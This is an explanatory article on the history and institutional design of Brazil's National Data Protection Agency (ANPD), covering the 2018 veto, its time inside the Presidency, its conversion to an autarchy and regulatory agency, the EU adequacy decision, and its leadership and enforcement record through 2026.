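# Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD): its history and institutional design

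## Why was the ANPD vetoed in 2018 and then created inside the Presidency?

The National Data Protection Agency (Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados, ANPD) is the federal body that enforces Brazil's general data protection law. It writes the detailed rules under that law, receives complaints, investigates companies and public bodies, and can fine companies or order them to stop using data. Its duties now also cover children's online safety and the conduct of internet platforms. A five-seat Board of Directors, which includes the director-president, runs the agency. It was called the National Data Protection Authority until September 2025. Congress designed the authority in 2018 as an entity separate from the government. President Michel Temer vetoed that design in August and, four months later, created the authority as part of the Presidency.

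### The law and its enforcer

Law 13.709 of 14 August 2018, known as the LGPD (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais), applies to individuals, companies and public bodies that handle personal data, online or on paper. It aims to protect freedom, privacy and the free development of the personality (Article 1, in Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018*, 2018). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per infraction.

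Much of the LGPD cannot work without an authority. In the text that Senado Federal, the upper house, approved in July 2018, a company must report a serious data leak within a "reasonable" time, and the authority decides what is reasonable. The authority also sets minimum security standards and must publish its method for calculating fines before using it. In Congresso Nacional's *Parecer (CN) nº 1, de 2019* (2019), a joint committee of deputies and senators counted more than fifty mentions of the authority in the law. The committee also found that, of roughly 120 countries with data protection laws, about 10% had no specialised body and another 10% had one that took orders from elsewhere in the executive, leaving close to 80% with an independent authority. It conceded that degrees of independence are very hard to measure.

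The ANPD's independence matters because the state is one of the largest holders of personal data, so an authority that answers to the President must regulate its own superiors. Bruno Bioni, founder of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, told the committee that citizens have no choice about handing their data to the government.

### Four legal forms

Brazilian law provides several forms of public body, which differ in how much control the government keeps. The direct administration consists of the Presidency, the ministries and the bodies inside them, none of which has its own legal personality. An autarchy (autarquia) is a separate public entity with its own legal personality, assets and budget. A ministry supervises it, but it is not part of that ministry. A special-regime autarchy has further protection from the government, such as fixed terms for its directors. A regulatory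 agency is a special-regime autarchy that also falls under Law 13.848, a general statute on federal agencies that dates only from June 2019.

| Form | Budget | Staff | Removal of its heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the direct administration | Part of the Presidency's or a ministry's budget | Posts that the government assigns | At the government's will, unless a law grants fixed terms |
| Autarchy | Its own, within the federal budget | Its own, in posts that a law creates | Usually at the President's will |
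| Special-regime autarchy | Its own, with the financial autonomy its founding law grants | Its own, in posts that a law creates | During a fixed term, only on the grounds in its founding law |
| Regulatory agency | Its own, as a separate unit in the federal budget system | Its own; it applies directly to the economic ministry for permission to hire | During a fixed term, only on grounds common to all agencies, such as resignation or a final conviction |

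A body with any of these legal forms is subject to the annual budget law, so even a regulatory agency depends on the government and Congress for money.

### The 2018 bill and Temer's veto

Congress chose to make the authority a special-regime autarchy linked to the Ministry of Justice. Article 55 of the Senado Federal text defined this status as administrative independence, no hierarchical subordination, fixed terms and security of tenure for the directors, and financial autonomy. The board had three members with four-year terms, but the first three were to serve three, four and five years so that no President could replace the whole board at once. Article 57 gave the authority its own revenues, including budget allocations, donations and fees for services. Articles 58 and 59 added the National Council for Personal Data Protection and Privacy (CNPD), an advisory council of 23 people from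 government, civil society, research and business. Brasil de Fato (2018) reported that the Senate passed the bill unanimously, with the same content that the Chamber of Deputies had approved in May.

Temer signed the LGPD on 14 August 2018 but vetoed Articles 55 to 59, which would have created the authority and its council. According to the one-sentence explanation in the list of vetoes, *PLC 53/18* (2018), the articles had a constitutional defect in the legislative process, under Article 61, §1, II, "e" and Article 37, XIX of the Constitution. Article 61 reserves to the President the right to introduce laws that create bodies of the federal executive, and Article 37 allows only a specific law to create an autarchy. Together, they prevent Congress from establishing an autarchy in the executive branch on its own initiative. Brazilian lawyers call a violation of this rule a defect of initiative.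 The stated reason was wholly procedural and included no objection to an independent authority as such.

It was debatable whether the defect existed, because the executive had sent Congress its own data protection bill, which Congress merged with an older one from 2012. Ilmar Galvão, a retired Supreme Court justice, and the law professor Jorge Octavio Lavocat Galvão wrote a legal opinion against the veto's reasoning, which Congresso em Foco's *Os desafios e a urgência da Lei de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2018) quoted. They argued that once the President has proposed a bill on a subject, Congress may reshape it as long as it does not increase spending. In their view, changing the enforcer from a government body into an autarchy did not increase spending, since the bill left its organisation to a presidential decree.

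Felipe Cascaes Bresciani, a legal official in the Casa Civil (the President's chief-of-staff office), gave the government's answer at a hearing the next year. He said that the executive had not foreseen an agency in the justification for its bill, that an election was near when Congress voted, and that a separate entity would increase public spending. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about cost. The Galvão opinion is persuasive on the bill's immediate effect, since Articles 55 to 59 created no paid posts beyond the board, but an autarchy with its own administration would eventually have needed money. The Supreme Court never ruled on the point because the articles never became law.

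Congress could still have overridden the veto with the votes of at least 257 deputies and 41 senators. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, lobbied party leaders for an override, and companies joined a manifesto calling for an authority with independent decisions and fixed terms. The coalition had learned from talks with the Casa Civil that the government's alternative would be subordinate to the executive. On 12 December, too few senators attended for a vote. The veto was on the agenda again a week later. The official tally, Congresso Nacional's *Resultado geral da apuração da cédula* (2018), lists every provision of Articles 55 to 59 as set aside for a separate vote and records no votes on any of them.

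### Provisional Measure 869

On 27 December 2018, in his last week in office, Temer signed Provisional Measure (MP) 869, which appeared in the official gazette the next day. A provisional measure is an act that the President issues alone, in matters of urgency and relevance, and that has the force of law immediately. It lapses unless Congress converts it into a law within 60 days, extendable to 120, not counting the congressional recess. A joint committee examines it before each house votes. If Congress changes the text, the amended version goes to the President, who can sign or veto it like any other bill.

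This route removed the defect of initiative, since the proposal now came from the President. The planning minister, Esteves Colnago, had sent Temer a draft on 6 December, while others were still campaigning for an override. In his covering note, in the government's file *EM nº 00239/2018 MP* (2018), Colnago argued that the matter was urgent enough for a provisional measure because the veto had left the LGPD without a regulator and created legal uncertainty. He added that the authority would cost nothing extra because its posts would come from existing government bodies.

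The signed text left the Presidency with considerable control over the ANPD. The new Article 55-A created the authority "without an increase in expenditure" as a federal administrative body within the Presidency. The President alone appointed its five directors and approved its structure by decree. The Casa Civil provided technical and administrative support until that decree took effect. Directors served four-year terms and could lose their posts only through resignation, a final court conviction or dismissal after disciplinary proceedings. But the President's chief of staff opened those proceedings, and the President could suspend the director while they were under way and made the final decision.

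MP 869 also left out the authority's own revenues and several of the powers and duties in the 2018 bill, including auditing those who handle data and answering individuals' petitions. In return, it gave the ANPD exclusive power to impose the LGPD's sanctions and made its interpretation of the law prevail over that of other public bodies. It also gave companies more time by moving the LGPD's start date from 18 to 24 months after publication, to August 2020, according to Mondaq's *Late Christmas Gifts from Brazil's President* (2018).

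### The case for and against the Presidency

The joint committee received 176 amendments, fifteen of which would have restored the vetoed form in whole or in part, and held four public hearings in April 2019. Luis Felipe Monteiro, the secretary for digital government, called the structure "the only viable" one and said it was transitional. None of the government's witnesses defended the Presidency as the ideal place for the authority. Monteiro added that the authority could start quickly without a budget for hiring, because other federal bodies must lend staff when the Presidency asks. Frederico Ceroy, a public prosecutor, preferred an authority inside the direct administration to the risk of having none.

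Only Luciano Timm, the national consumer secretary, questioned whether the authority needed to be independent. He had not seen empirical studies showing that it had to be an independent autarchy, and he wanted a cost-benefit analysis first. The committee's comparison of countries showed how common independent authorities were but not how well they performed, so it did not really address his objection.

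Opposition came from both civil society and industry. Bia Barbosa, of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, argued that an authority needs operational, technical and financial autonomy to investigate, and that the European Commission looks for the same qualities. Carlos Oliveira, a diplomat at the European Union's mission in Brazil, asked for an authority free from political influence. Laura Schertel, a law professor at the University of Brasília, doubted that the hybrid model would satisfy the OECD's recommendations and thought the directors' rank in the civil service too low. Marcelo Bechara, representing the broadcasters' association Abert, said nobody knew whether a company in a dispute could appeal the board's decision to the President. The telecoms companies' representative also wanted a special autarchy. Copetti and Cella (2019), in *A salvaguarda da privacidade e a Autoridade Nacional de Proteção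 de Dados*, concluded that MP 869 had removed features essential to the authority.

The committee's rapporteur was Orlando Silva, the deputy whose report had proposed the authority in 2018. He agreed with the critics but still recommended placing the authority inside the Presidency. In the Congresso Nacional report of 7 May 2019, he wrote that an independent autarchy would be desirable, but that Supreme Court rulings narrowly limit how far Congress may amend a proposal that only the President can make. Changing the authority's legal nature again risked a second veto, which would leave the law with no enforcer. He chose to strengthen the authority within the Presidency and add a clause requiring the government to turn it into an autarchy within two years.

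### Law 13.853 and the "transitory" authority

Both houses approved the amended measure in May, and President Jair Bolsonaro, Temer's successor, signed it as Law 13.853 on 8 July 2019. Most of Silva's safeguards survived. The Senate now had to approve the President's choices for the board. The President could suspend a director during disciplinary proceedings only if the special commission handling the case recommended it. The ANPD gained autonomy in its decisions as well as in technical matters, and Congress restored its revenues and most of its lost powers. After witnesses warned of a "fines industry", fines went to a public fund for collective rights instead of the authority.

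The enacted law placed a weaker obligation on the government to create an autarchy than Silva had proposed. Article 55-A kept the ANPD as a body of the Presidency, created without added expense, and described its legal nature as "transitory". The executive had to assess whether to turn it into a special-regime autarchy within two years of its internal structure taking effect, but was free to decide either way. The article also allowed posts to be filled only if the annual budget authorised it.

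Bolsonaro vetoed nine provisions. In Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), he vetoed the authority's power to charge fees for its services, arguing that a temporary body of the direct administration should be funded from the federal budget "until its transformation into an autarchy". Five of the other vetoes concerned sanctions. Temer had already vetoed the power to suspend a database or ban a company from processing data, citing the stability of the financial system. Congress restored that power, and Bolsonaro vetoed it for much the same reason.

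This time Congress overrode the President on sanctions, rejecting all five vetoes on 24 September 2019. It upheld three others, including the one on fees, according to Serpro's *Congresso aprecia vetos à legislação de proteção de dados pessoais* (2019), a notice from the federal data-processing company. The ninth veto, which removed a right to have a human review automated decisions, also stood in the end. The suspensions and bans apply to public bodies too, but the ANPD may use them only after it has imposed a milder penalty in the same case. The ANPD could therefore order a ministry to stop processing data, even though its own budget and staff came from the Presidency.

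### From the law to a working authority

For more than a year after Law 13.853, the ANPD existed only in law. Bolsonaro approved its internal structure and table of posts in Decree 10.474 of 26 August 2020, but the decree was to take effect only when the official gazette published the appointment of the first director-president. The LGPD itself came into force on 18 September 2020, so for several weeks companies had to obey a law whose regulator had no directors. Congress had lessened the impact in June by postponing the sanctions until August 2021.

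The first directors took office in November 2020, and the authority began work, 27 months after Temer's veto. Their arrival also started the two-year period for the review under Article 55-A. The government converted the ANPD into an autarchy in June 2022, five months before that period would have ended.

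## Did leaving the Presidency in 2022 make the ANPD independent?

The conversion of June 2022 gave the ANPD its own legal personality, assets and budget, but no permanent staff or new source of income. The ANPD was legally no longer part of the Presidency, but it still depended on the government for money and staff, and for a time on the Presidency for administrative support.

### Working inside the Presidency

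From November 2020 to June 2022, the ANPD used the Presidency's money and staff and did not control its own spending, according to *The Path Forward for the Brazilian National Data Protection Authority (ANPD)* (2022), a policy brief from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. It recruited civil servants from other public bodies, and the Presidency's General-Secretariat gave it administrative support.

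Decree 10.474 also limited the ANPD's authority to interpret the law. It repeated the LGPD's rule that the ANPD has the final word, within the administration, on what the law means, but added an exception for the duties of the Advocacia-Geral da União (AGU), which provides the federal government's lawyers. The exception was vague, and on one reading it let those lawyers overrule the ANPD. Sarlet and Rodriguez (2023), in *Alternatives for an adequate structuring of the national data protection authority (ANPD)*, report that some critics saw the exception as a threat to the authority's autonomy.

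The same decree gave the government strong influence over who sat on the CNPD, the advisory council. Civil society and labour organisations could nominate members, but the ANPD's board, itself chosen by the President, cut the nominations to three for each seat, and the President picked from those. Members of Congress called this a "double filter", and there was a proposal in the Chamber of Deputies to suspend parts of the decree.

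The hardest problem was supervising the government itself, because any ANPD investigation of a government data leak would have meant one part of the executive investigating another. In 2020 Brazilians learned that a Health Ministry database had exposed the data of 243 million people, shortly after leaked passwords had given access to the records of 16 million people diagnosed with COVID-19.

### The argument over the Presidency link

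Carvalho (2020), an AGU lawyer, wrote *A natureza jurídica da Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados* in late 2019, before the authority had any directors. Carvalho assessed the ANPD's legal form against the theory of the regulatory state, which holds that complex sectors need technical regulators at a distance from politicians. Brazil has followed this theory since 1996, when it created its first regulatory agency, the electricity regulator Aneel, as a special-regime autarchy.

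On this theory, a regulator needs directors with fixed terms and no superior who can overrule them. It also needs control of its own money, staff and internal organisation. Directors with fixed terms can achieve little if a superior can reverse their decisions or the government can freeze the funds for inspections. Carvalho found that the LGPD promised "technical and decision-making autonomy" but did not guarantee autonomy over the budget. He concluded that the ANPD could not fully use the autonomy it had.

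Carvalho also considered the rival view of the legal scholar Alexandre dos Santos Aragão, who argues that real autonomy matters more than separate legal personality, since a new public entity without autonomy will work no better than a ministry. Carvalho offered the public prosecution service and the federal audit court as possible parallels, because both are powerful though neither is an autarchy. By this standard, an authority inside the Presidency could be independent. But Aragão's model requires that nobody in the hierarchy control the regulator, and Carvalho thought this implausible for a body so close to the President.

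He pointed to political pressure on the state oil company Petrobras over fuel prices to show how readily Brazilian governments interfere. He also cited a 2006 AGU opinion that allows a regulatory agency's decisions to be appealed to the ministry that oversees it, though he called such control wholly exceptional. These examples support his doubts about the Presidency, but because both concern entities with their own legal personality, they also suggest that an autarchy would remain open to political pressure.

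The OECD criticised the arrangement in October 2020, a month before the first directors took office. *Enhancing trust in the digital economy* (2020), a chapter of the OECD's review of Brazil's digital policy, described an authority inside the Presidency with guaranteed technical autonomy. According to IR Global's *ANPD is transformed into an autarchy of special nature* (2022), the OECD doubted that the authority could be fully independent partly because it was a body of the federal administration. The OECD recommended that Brazil amend the law so that the ANPD would have "full independence from the date of its establishment". It also wanted transparent rules, based on technical expertise, for appointments to the board and the CNPD. The government did not amend the law, and the ANPD opened inside the Presidency.

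Defenders of the arrangement could point out that the LGPD promised the ANPD autonomy in its decisions and described its legal form as transitory. They could also cite Uruguay, whose data protection authority is part of the direct administration but has technical autonomy by law. The European Commission still recognised Uruguay's data protection as adequate in 2012. Sarlet and Rodriguez use this case to argue that independence does not come from formal separation alone.

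The Uruguayan example is weaker as evidence of how such an authority treats its own government. In a study by a Brazilian consumer institute, which Sarlet and Rodriguez cite, civil society representatives in Uruguay suspected "political filters" in the supervision of public bodies. The study also found no record that Argentina penalised any public body between 2001 and May 2019 for misusing personal data. That period includes the first years after Argentina's authority moved from the Justice Ministry to a separate agency in 2017.

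### From provisional measure to Law 14.460

Constitutional Amendment 115, of February 2022, added the protection of personal data, online and offline, to the fundamental rights in Article 5. It also made the federal government responsible for organising and supervising data protection. The amendment did not settle the ANPD's legal form, but made it harder to justify a regulator that answered to one of the largest holders of data.

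Bolsonaro issued MP 1.124 on 13 June 2022, and the change in the ANPD's status took effect when the official gazette published the measure the next day. The stated reason for the change was the breadth of the ANPD's powers, which cover both the public and private sectors, according to Hi-Network's *Brazil's data protection authority to gain independence from presidential office*. Temer's 2018 objection did not apply because the measure came from the President. The left, the right and the CNPD supported it, though the CNPD warned Congress not to use it to amend the substance of the LGPD. Congress converted the measure into Law 14.460 on 25 October 2022.

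| Matter | Inside the Presidency | Under Law 14.460 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | None of its own | Its own, as a special-regime autarchy |
| Assets | The Presidency's | Its own |
| Budget | Part of the Presidency's | Its own, within the federal budget |
| Filling of posts | Only with authorisation in the annual budget law | The LGPD no longer sets this condition, though general budget rules apply |
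| Appointment of directors | The President chooses, the Senate approves | No change |
| Size of the board | Five directors | No change |
| Source of staff | Civil servants from other public bodies | No career of its own |
| Fees for services | None, after the 2019 veto | None |

The new Article 55-A retained the promise of technical and decision-making autonomy and added the assets and the separate legal status. Article 9 of Law 14.460 repealed the old conditions on posts and finances. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026) gives particular weight to this repeal, because those conditions had made the ANPD's operation and finances depend on the executive's authorisation.

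The law did less for the authority's income. When Bolsonaro vetoed fees in 2019, he cited the ANPD's temporary status. The conversion ended that status, but his measure did not restore the fees. The ANPD could still receive donations and subsidies, but most of its money came from the federal budget.

The ANPD could also continue to depend on the Presidency for everyday administration for up to two and a half years after becoming legally separate from it. Under a joint order of 29 September 2022, the Presidency's General-Secretariat was to keep providing administrative support during a transition that could last until 31 December 2024.

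### The link to the Ministry of Justice

Every federal autarchy is linked to a ministry or to the Presidency. The ANPD at first remained linked to the Presidency. Decree 11.348 of 1 January 2023, issued on the first day of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's new government, moved it to the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, the ministry Congress had chosen in the 2018 bill.

A link gives a minister powers of supervision, which are weaker than those of a superior within the same ministry. Decree-Law 200 of 1967, the basic statute on the federal administration, lets ministers receive an autarchy's reports and accounts, approve its annual budget proposal, order audits and intervene for reasons of public interest. The LGPD narrows these powers over the ANPD by protecting the authority's decisions and leaving the choice of directors to the President and the Senate. The AGU opinion that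 Carvalho cited leaves some doubt about whether the ANPD's decisions can be appealed to the minister, but the LGPD gives the ANPD the final administrative word on the law's meaning, which suggests that they cannot.

The budget was the clearest practical constraint. Until 2025 the ANPD submitted its budget through the Ministry of Justice, according to *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the data protection authorities of EU member states. The ministry also contained the Federal Police and the national consumer secretariat, which both hold personal data and which the ANPD had to work with.

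The LGPD excludes data that the state uses solely for public safety or criminal investigation, which reduces conflict with the police but also protects citizens less. Brazil's Supreme Court has held that the law's main principles still apply in those fields. The EDPB asked the Commission to clarify what powers the ANPD has over law enforcement bodies. In its final decision, the Commission noted that the ANPD had already investigated public authorities in this area and issued guidance to them.

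### Autonomy and capacity

In the Oxford brief, Beatriz Kira set out what the conversion had left undone. She wrote it in October 2022 for the Lemann Foundation Programme, a public-sector research programme, before Congress approved the measure. She defined capacity as resources and professional staff, and autonomy as independence from both politicians and industry. Her evidence included interviews from January to March 2022 with current and former officials of the ANPD and other federal bodies. The interviews therefore cover the authority only before its conversion, and her account of the new autarchy is a forecast.

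Lack of money was the most direct problem. Kira found "severe budgetary constraints" that limited what committed officials could do, and recommended a fee on companies that process large amounts of data. Her models included the EU's charge on very large online platforms, which can reach 0.05% of their annual worldwide net income, and the 85,000 reais that Brazil's competition authority charges to review a merger. But some observers feared that reopening the LGPD would invite other amendments.

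A fee would make the ANPD less dependent on general taxation, but it would not free the ANPD from the annual budget law. It could also make the ANPD more reliant on the companies it supervises, so the fee would need to be compulsory and set by a fixed formula.

Conversion into an autarchy threatened to make the ANPD's staffing problems worse. As a body of the Presidency, the ANPD could pick specialists from across the federal government. Kira expected it to lose this freedom and, from 1 January 2027, to hire only from a general pool of public policy specialists, who work in every area of government and would know less about data protection. In September 2025, the government partly addressed this concern by announcing a dedicated career track for the agency.

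The shortage of specialists also created a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the companies it oversees. Private firms wanted people who understood the LGPD, but few universities taught it. At the University of São Paulo, Kira found only four courses that mentioned the law, all optional. Officials might therefore treat companies leniently in the hope of a later job. Directors had to wait six months before taking related private work, but the ANPD's coordinators and project managers did not. The bodies that enforce this rule could only apply the full six months or waive it. Kira proposed extending the rule to these staff and letting the enforcers set the length of the wait case by case.

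She thought the ANPD's own practices offered some protection, since it consulted the public on its draft rules and explained why it accepted or rejected suggestions. Its wide remit may also help, because a regulator that supervises every industry is harder for any single industry to capture.

Kira's remaining concern was coordination between public bodies. In May 2021 the ANPD, the competition authority, the consumer secretariat and federal prosecutors issued a joint statement on WhatsApp's new privacy policy. Their cooperation depended heavily on personal relationships between senior officials, and the prosecutors later voiced reservations about the commitments from WhatsApp and Facebook. Kira suggested that each body name staff responsible for cooperation and that the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee coordinate their work, on the model of a British forum of digital regulators. The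 committee's members are part-time volunteers, so the plan would need money, a permanent secretariat and new legislation.

Sarlet and Rodriguez likewise considered formal separation insufficient. They put more emphasis on expertise and recommended continuing education for the ANPD's staff and technical agreements with other institutions.

### The European Union's assessment

The EU assessed the ANPD's independence when it decided whether personal data could flow freely to Brazil. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the European Commission can declare another country's protection "adequate", which lets companies send data there without further authorisation. The protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and an independent authority must enforce it. The Commission opened the formal process for Brazil on 5 September 2025, the European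 Data Protection Board (EDPB) gave its opinion on 4 November, and the Commission adopted its decision on 26 January 2026.

Both bodies reached a favourable view. The European Commission dated the ANPD's independence to the 2022 reform and found that the authority could manage its own spending and hiring. It noted that the law allows directors to be dismissed only on limited grounds, and that no director had faced disciplinary proceedings. The board had also stayed in place when the government changed in 2023. That is real evidence of political independence, because Lula inherited directors whom Bolsonaro had appointed, but it does not show whether the government used the budget to put pressure on them.

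The ANPD has also acted against the government. It issued several warnings to the Ministry of Health for violations including failure to provide an impact assessment and failure to report a data breach. The law does not let the ANPD fine public bodies, so in such cases it must rely on warnings and orders.

The EDPB welcomed the special status and the repeal of the old financial conditions. Its one reservation about outside influence concerned the CNPD, which includes representatives of the executive, Congress and the courts, and can propose strategy and recommend action to the ANPD. The EDPB wanted to know how far these proposals shaped the authority's work. The Commission's final decision states that the CNPD is purely advisory, has no enforcement powers and cannot bind the ANPD, but it does not assess how much influence the CNPD has in practice.

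Both assessments came after the September 2025 reform, which turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency that sends its budget directly to the planning ministry. The EDPB treated direct submission as a simpler procedure for an authority that already had financial independence. The change matters more on Carvalho's reasoning, because a ministry that a regulator must go through to get its budget can limit the regulator without interfering in its decisions.

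Article 52 of the GDPR treats resources as part of independence, requiring EU governments to give their authorities the people, money and premises they need. The EDPB also linked staff and budget to independence, and welcomed the plan for more than 200 new posts. But the ANPD's budget for 2025 was about 18.2 million reais, little more than a third of the maximum fine for a single infraction. The Commission reported the budget and the growth in the authority's staff, but didn't compare the budget with the workload.

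The Commission will have to return to the question, because it must monitor how Brazil applies its rules and carry out a first review within four years (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). If protection deteriorates, the Commission can suspend, amend or repeal the decision.

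## Who runs the ANPD, and what did its first leadership achieve?

The President still chooses the ANPD's five directors, subject to the Senate's approval. Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior, an Army colonel in the reserve, led the board from November 2020 to November 2026. In those six years the ANPD opened 36 sanction proceedings, the formal cases that can end in a penalty, and concluded eight. It also imposed one very large fine on TikTok's owner.

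### How directors are chosen and removed

Directors must be Brazilians with a university education, an unblemished reputation and high standing in their field, according to Planalto's *Lei nº 13.709* (2018), the Presidency's consolidated text of the LGPD. Anyone who replaces a director partway through a four-year term serves only the rest of that term.

The 2019 rules on removing directors still apply. The main protection they give directors is a special commission of tenured federal civil servants, which handles disciplinary cases. The President cannot suspend a director without its recommendation.

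Law 15.352, which confirmed the ANPD as a regulatory agency in February 2026, let the sitting directors finish their terms. Article 12 puts all later appointments under the LGPD, the general agency statute and Law 9.986 of 2000, which governs the directors of regulatory agencies (Imprensa Nacional, *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026*, 2026). Congress tightened Law 9.986 in 2019 through *Lei nº 13.848, de 25 de junho de 2019* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2019).

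| Matter | LGPD | Law 9.986 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Four years | Five years |
| Reappointment | No ban | Banned, except for someone who filled a vacancy of two years or less |
| Experience | High standing in the field | Also ten years in the field as a senior manager or independent professional, or four years in certain senior or academic posts |
| Political ties | No specific rule | Bars ministers, legislators, party officers and their close relatives, and anyone who helped to run a party or campaign in the past 36 months |
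| Grounds for removal | Resignation, final conviction, disciplinary dismissal | Much the same, plus breach of the bans on outside work and party activity |

Law 15.352 did not amend the four-year term in the LGPD, so the two statutes now set different term lengths. The five-year term probably prevails, because Article 17 applies Law 9.986's rule that directors' terms should end in different years, with a transition for the first appointments.

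Law 9.986 bars people from a regulatory agency's board if they have a direct or indirect stake in a company in the sector it regulates. This makes sense for electricity or aviation, but nearly every company in Brazil handles personal data, so a literal reading could exclude anyone who owns shares from the ANPD's board.

### The first five terms

Bolsonaro appointed the first board on 6 November 2020, according to the timeline in *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Ortunho, 2025). The LGPD gave the first directors terms of two, three, four, five and six years so that one seat would open each year.

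| Director | Background | First term | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam Wimmer | Lawyer and civil servant at the communications ministry | Two years | November 2022, then reappointed |
| Nairane Farias Rabelo Leitão | Lawyer in private practice | Three years | November 2023 |
| Joacil Basilio Rael | Army officer, adviser at the state telecoms company Telebras | Four years | November 2024 |
| Arthur Pereira Sabbat | Army officer, information security director at the Presidency's security office | Five years | November 2025 |
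| Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior | Army officer, president of Telebras | Six years | November 2026 |

Like the staggering in the 2018 bill, this kept a new President from replacing the whole board at once, which delays a President's control of the board but does not prevent it. After Lula took office in January 2023, he could not replace Leitão until the end of that year, or Rael until a year later. His appointees could not become a majority until Sabbat left, almost three years into Lula's term.

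The LGPD's four-year terms also had a flaw, because with five seats, two terms must end in the same year. If each successor's term starts when the previous one ends, the terms for Wimmer's and Ortunho's seats will both end in November 2026, just after a presidential election, and again in 2030. Five-year terms remove the problem by allowing exactly one vacancy a year.

### The advisory council

The CNPD has 23 unpaid members. Five represent the federal executive. The Senate, the Chamber of Deputies, the national councils of the judiciary and of public prosecutors, and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee have one seat each. Civil society, research institutions and employers' confederations have three each, and business and labour have two each. The council advises the ANPD, commissions studies, and reports each year on national data protection policy. The CNPD's *Relatório das Atividades*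 (2025) records 72 applications for the civil society seats in the 2023 selection, which suggests real interest in the council, although the board and the President decide who joins.

### Ortunho and the military directors

Ortunho had headed Telebras, which gave him experience running a public telecommunications body but not protecting individual rights. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD com 78% dos processos sancionadores*, says he was controversial from the moment he was nominated, mainly because Bolsonaro had put military officers on the board of an authority that protects fundamental rights.

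The objection is that the ANPD stands between citizens and the state, while military officers come from a hierarchy the President commands. The Presidency's security office, where Sabbat had worked, deals with intelligence as well as information security. The rule on terms was designed to limit the President's influence, but it prolonged the effect of Bolsonaro's most disputed choice. He gave the two civilians the shortest terms and the three officers the longest, so officers held three of the five seats until November 2024.

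The officers arguably had relevant expertise, because security is a large part of data protection and a new authority needed people who understood networks and government systems. But the LGPD also requires judgements about consent, discrimination and the limits of state power, and telecoms and military experience give little training in these.

Ortunho said of the TikTok fine, "Our work is technical" (Panho, 2026, *‘Nosso trabalho é técnico’, diz presidente da ANPD sobre multa milionária*). In September 2026, he replied to critics who accused the ANPD of censorship by calling it "a body of the state" (Motta, 2026, *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por ‘superpoderes’ e defende cerco às redes*). Brazilians use this phrase for institutions that serve permanent public purposes rather than the programme of whoever is in power. Ortunho has served under two opposed Presidents, which gives his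 claim some support.

The ANPD's decisions against public bodies offer a better test. TozziniFreire's *Relatório das decisões da Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, a law firm's review of the cases decided in 2023 and 2024, lists seven public bodies and one company, Telekall Infoservice. The public bodies include the Ministry of Health and the national social security institute, so a board with a military majority acted against the federal government. However, these decisions all came after Bolsonaro had left office, and none concerned a military, police or intelligence body. The LGPD also excludes national defence and state security, so the board had few chances to judge the institutions that prompted the original objection.

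### Six years of enforcement

The LGPD's sanctions took effect in August 2021, but the ANPD did not publish the required method for calculating fines until February 2023. According to TozziniFreire's *Dois anos de fiscalização*, the ANPD had applied eight sanctions by mid-2025. Only one was a fine, of 14,400 reais, because the others went to public bodies, which the ANPD cannot fine.

Complaints grew far faster than cases. From July 2023 to June 2025, the ANPD received 723 reports of security incidents and 9,629 complaints and petitions, the latter more than nineteen times as many as in its previous monitoring period. In the same two years, it opened 35 inspections and three sanction proceedings.

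According to the ANPD's review of its first six years, which Queiroz reported in November 2026, the authority had opened 70 inspections since November 2020, about twelve a year. Of its 36 sanction proceedings, 28 were still pending in October 2026.

Of the ANPD's 36 sanction proceedings in six years, 21 came from a single exercise and only 15 from everything else. In that exercise, the ANPD checked whether 56 public bodies and companies had named a data protection officer and given people a way to contact them. Twenty-seven corrected everything, eight received notices to fix problems, and 21 faced sanction proceedings because they did not answer.

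Some pending cases concern much more serious harm. The ANPD is investigating the telecoms company Claro over signs that it shared too much customer data with Serasa, a credit bureau. Other cases involve an incident that exposed the data of about 500,000 patients of a health institute, and a flaw in the app Sapphos that affected about 14,000 users. The city government of Feira de Santana, Bahia, disclosed information about more than 600 people with HIV or other health conditions.

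### The case for guidance first

The ANPD calls its approach responsive regulation. It starts with guidance and prevention, then asks for corrections, and penalises only those who do not cooperate. The case for this is strongest when a law is new and covers almost every organisation in the country. Many violations come from ignorance, and a small authority can correct more of them with a guide or a letter than through years of litigation.

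The check on 56 organisations partly supports this argument. Nearly half complied fully without a penalty, and the ANPD reserved proceedings for those that ignored it. But more than a third ignored it, which suggests that many organisations did not take its requests seriously. Naming a contact person also takes little effort, so the result gives little indication of whether a company would abandon a profitable use of data on the ANPD's advice.

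The 28 pending proceedings are also hard to interpret. TozziniFreire counted 18 proceedings in total in mid-2025, so about half of the 36 may be recent, which would partly explain why so many are pending. The number of completed cases is more troubling. The firm had already found eight sanctions in decisions from 2023 and 2024, and the ANPD's review also lists eight cases concluded by October 2026. The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that the ANPD finished few cases, if any, in nearly two years.

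None of these totals measures compliance. A regulator that issues few penalties may have persuaded companies to change, or it may have overlooked them. Queiroz argues that the ANPD needs to publish how many organisations corrected their practices and whether they obeyed its orders. Without such figures, the published record gives little indication of whether the guidance-first approach is working.

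### Unfinished rules

Rule-making was slower still. The ANPD's regulatory agenda for 2025–2026 had 19 items. By October 2026, it had finished or closed two, 16 were in progress, and one had not started. Ten of the agenda's original 16 items came from the previous agenda, according to the ANPD's *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (2026).

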